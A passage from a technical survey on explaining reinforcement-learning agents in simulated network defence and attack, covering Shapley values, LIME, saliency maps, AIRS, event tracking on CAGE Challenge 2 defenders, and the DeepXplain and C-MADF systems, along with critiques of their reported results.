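| Feature | Probability of the action: visible / hidden | Influence on behaviour | Expected reward: visible / hidden | Influence on outcome |
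|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1.0 / 0.5 | +0.5 | −3 / −3 | 0 |
| Root access | 1.0 / 0.1 | +0.9 | −4 / −36.4 | +32.4 |

An analyst who saw only the influences on behaviour might work almost as hard to protect the flag from tampering as to protect the root-access reading.

A feature can influence an agent's behaviour and make the outcome worse. In a taxi simulation that Beechey and colleagues tested, the agent has to collect a passenger before driving to the destination. Before the pickup, seeing the destination reduced the agent's expected reward. When the agent didn't know the passenger's location, knowing the destination made it more likely to drive there with an empty taxi.

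They also show why explaining a Q-value does not solve the problem. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the agent earns a reward of 8 from one starting square whether or not it can see its coordinates. Shapley values for the Q-value still give its vertical position a weight of −0.5. Hiding the position changes the predicted reward but not the agent's behaviour, so the actual reward stays the same. LIME has the same limitation when applied to a Q-value, because it changes the input to the prediction without letting the agent act on the changed input.

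Measuring outcomes requires a simulator and a lot of computing time. With one column per host, there are 8,192 possible sets of visible features. Running 100 episodes of 100 steps for each set would take about 82 million simulated steps to explain one observation. Beechey and colleagues suggest sampling the sets instead, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same definitions. The results also depend on which attacker the simulation uses.

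A less demanding approach is to turn an attribution into a prediction and test it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen did this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020) for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a game-playing agent. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, saliency maps had highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the wall left to right, the highlighting did not consistently follow the tunnel. They concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

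The same test works on a network defender. If LIME gives a scan of Enterprise1 a large weight in the agent's decision to place a decoy there, an analyst might infer that the agent protects whichever server the attacker scans. Moving the scan to Enterprise3 should then move the decoy too. If it doesn't, the analyst's inference is wrong, though LIME's explanation of the original decision may still be correct.

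### Finding the steps that decided the result

Someone reviewing a failed defence usually wants to know where it went wrong before asking why the agent acted as it did. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS* (2023), describe a method that scores steps instead of features. AIRS learns to predict an episode's final reward r from its sequence of states:

$$r \approx \sum_{t} \theta(x_t)\,g(x_t) + b$$

A recurrent network turns the states up to step t into a summary x_t. Two further networks then calculate a value g(x_t) and a weight θ(x_t), and b is a constant. Training uses many recorded episodes and adds a penalty that encourages similar episodes to get similar weights. To explain an episode, AIRS discards the half whose states correlate least with the final reward and ranks the remaining steps by the size of θ. (This ranking ignores g, so a step could rank highly even if θ × g, its contribution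 to the predicted reward, is close to zero.)

Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on agents that drive a car, alter malware to evade detection, cheat in cryptocurrency mining, and move through a network as an attacker. None of these agents defends a network. The network attacker operated in Microsoft's simulator, CyberBattleSim, on one network with machines connected in a chain and another with machines connected at random.

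To check the rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's action at the top-ranked step with a random one, let the agent continue, and measured how much the final reward changed. They then divided this by the change when they did the same at a randomly chosen step. AIRS had the highest ratio in every task, but its advantage was small on the random network, where the average change was 1,539 for the step AIRS picked and 1,444 for a random step, a ratio of 1.07. Five of the seven other methods scored below 1, so they were worse than picking a step at random.

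The researchers also timed an exhaustive search, which tries a random action at every step of an episode. For 500 episodes on the random network, this took 13,525 seconds, or about 27 seconds per episode, while AIRS took 448 seconds in total, including training. An analyst investigating a single incident in a simulator could easily wait 27 seconds for a direct measurement. The researchers rule out exhaustive search as too slow, which it clearly is for driving, where it takes about 17 minutes per episode. AIRS is more useful when there are many episodes, or when there are only logs and no simulator.

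The most convincing result in the paper is a pair of faults that AIRS helped to find in CyberBattleSim. In one failed attack, AIRS picked out a step in the middle of the episode. Replacing that single action with a random one led the agent to take over the whole network. In the original run, the agent had kept attacking machines it already controlled. Yu and colleagues traced this to the reward, which paid for attacks between captured machines and left out the cost of time. They corrected the faults, trained new agents and measured how often each one captured the network in 500 runs:

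| Reward design | Chain network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| With the cost of time | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| No reward for attacking captured machines | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

LIME could have shown which features made the agent repeat an attack, but not that the repetition caused the agent to fail. An analyst can use AIRS or the exhaustive search to find the important steps, then run LIME only on those.

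An important step may be a good decision or a mistake. In the mining task, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's action with a random alternative in each of the five states that AIRS selected most often. The reward rose for two of the states and fell for the other three.

### Tracking what actions achieve

Claypoole and colleagues studied agents without using feature attribution. They ran two defenders from CAGE Challenge 2, Cardiffuni (first place) and Mindrake (third place), for 9,000 episodes each. They recorded the true state of each host before every defensive action and compared it with the state after both the defender and the attacker had acted. When the two acted on different hosts, the researchers could attribute any change on a host to one of them.

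According to the paper's abstract, certain important actions are "between 40% and 99% ineffective". The detailed results support this range, but it covers both the attacker and the defender, and the figures near 40% appear to come from the attacker.

| Action | Side | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Defender | Over 99% had no user-level attacker to evict |
| Restore | Defender | 65% to 70% were on hosts with only user-level access |
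| Escalate privileges | Attacker | 40% to 45% were on hosts it already fully controlled |
| Discover services | Attacker | About 40% were on hosts it had already scanned |

About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% were Removes on a host where the attacker had user-level access. If both are percentages of all actions, only about 1 Remove in 215 could have removed the attacker. A LIME explanation of one of the other Removes could be faithful even though the action achieved nothing.

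Claypoole and colleagues call this "especially devastating" for Cardiffuni, which seems too strong for the agent that won. Remove carries no penalty, so a useless one only takes the place of an action that might have helped more. When there was no exploit to respond to, Cardiffuni usually defaulted to Remove, while Mindrake set up decoys.

The researchers also describe Restore as often "overkill", because Remove would have worked on a host with user-level access and carried no penalty. That is true in hindsight, but the defender may not know which level of access the attacker has. By the researchers' count, about a fifth to a quarter of successful exploits gave privileged access immediately, and Remove doesn't work against that. If the defender can't tell the cases apart and a quarter are privileged, Restore's certain penalty of 1 is better than trying Remove whenever a failed Remove would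 lead to a penalty of more than 4, and disruption of the operational server carries a penalty of 10 per step.

Event tracking needs the true state, so it works best in a simulator, and it doesn't show which inputs led to an action. But it can reveal patterns that feature weights can't. For example, both defenders usually cleared a compromised host within one or two steps, and decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given privileged access directly.

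*Unveiling the Black Box* covers a longer period, the agent's training. It criticises LIME and SHAP for ignoring the order of decisions and how a policy develops. Its framework has two layers. The strategic layer tracks when an attacking agent shifts from exploring a network to exploiting what it has found. The tactical layer follows the Q-values, the errors in the agent's reward predictions and the past experiences that training reuses most.

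This revealed a problem that the total reward had not shown. Prioritised experience replay, which trains more often on steps where the agent's predictions were most wrong, can make learning worse in large networks. The framework could help a developer catch such problems early, but it needs access to the training process, which a customer auditing a finished defender usually lacks. The researchers rate the framework's diagnostic value "High" and that of LIME and SHAP "Low", based on their own judgement rather than a measurement.

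### Building the explanation into the defender

Because LIME can't change what a policy has learned, some researchers argue that explanation should be part of how a defender learns and acts. Two systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, extend a defender called DeepStage. It turns system records into a graph of which processes, files and connections caused which others, estimates the stage of the attack, and chooses an action with PPO. DeepXplain adds an explanation of each decision, consisting of the most important part of the graph, the most important earlier steps and the stored features that most affected the action. Training then maximises

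$$J = J_{\text{RL}} - 0.1\,L_{\text{align}} + 0.05\,\text{Conf}$$

where J_RL is the ordinary reward objective. L_align is a penalty that grows when the features driving the action differ from those that the graph and the estimated stage support. Conf rewards explanations that are concentrated and consistent with the policy.

| | DeepStage | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score across attack stages | 0.887 | 0.915 |
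| Attacks stopped before a critical stage | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Explanation confidence (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Explanation fidelity (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of the graph needed to explain a decision | 0.46 | 0.31 |

For the last three rows, Phan and Bauschert applied the same kinds of explanation to DeepStage after training. The attacks came from scripted playbooks on a test network, and the results are averages over ten runs.

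The number of attacks that reached a critical stage fell by about a third, from 15.3% to 10.4%. This is the strongest argument for the approach, because it suggests that training on explanations can improve the defence itself. The gain in confidence is much weaker evidence, since training rewarded the agent for that score. Fidelity also improved, which is more meaningful because it was not part of the objective. The researchers measured fidelity by removing the highlighted evidence and checking how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell.

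C-MADF, the system in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, limits the defender to a roadmap of permitted steps, which it builds from a graph of causes and effects learned from past records. For example, after an initial alert, the defender must collect evidence before it can declare the threat resolved. Two policies then assess each situation. One earns rewards for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If they disagree too much, or if a score for the quality of the explanation is too low, a human decides.

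This can prevent some bad sequences of actions, which LIME can't do, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the learned graph is. The paper proves that if each step has at most a 1% chance of following a false link in the graph, a 100-step investigation will contain at most one such step on average. It assumes a limit on that chance and doesn't measure one.

On CICIoT2023, a public collection of labelled traffic from internet-connected devices, C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. C-MADF also found 96.1% of the attacks. Removing the causal graph raised its false-alarm rate to 59.4%, and removing the cautious policy raised it to 21.2%.

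However, this experiment tested only whether C-MADF could label traffic as an attack or harmless, not whether it chose good responses on a live network. The published precision, recall and false-alarm rates also imply that about 85% of the test records were attacks. If attacks made up 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, only about 35% of C-MADF's alarms would be real, compared with 99.7% in the test.

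The explanation score in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also needs checking. The paper reports that high scores go with agreement between the two policies, but the score is partly calculated from that agreement. The paper acknowledges that future tests should measure whether the score helps staff, for instance by recording how quickly they decide and how often they overrule the system.

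An explanation built into a defender can therefore be wrong or misleading, as LIME's can. DeepXplain's attributions use gradients, and an analyst could test them like any other attribution, by changing the highlighted evidence. Neither paper compares its explanations with LIME's, so it is unclear which would describe the same decision more faithfully.

Both systems also have to be trained from the start, with data and a design that an organisation may not have. This may be worthwhile for a new defender, particularly if rules about the order of actions matter more than flexibility. An organisation can apply LIME to a defender already in use without retraining it. Retraining would produce a different policy, and studying that policy would not show why the old one restored a particular server.
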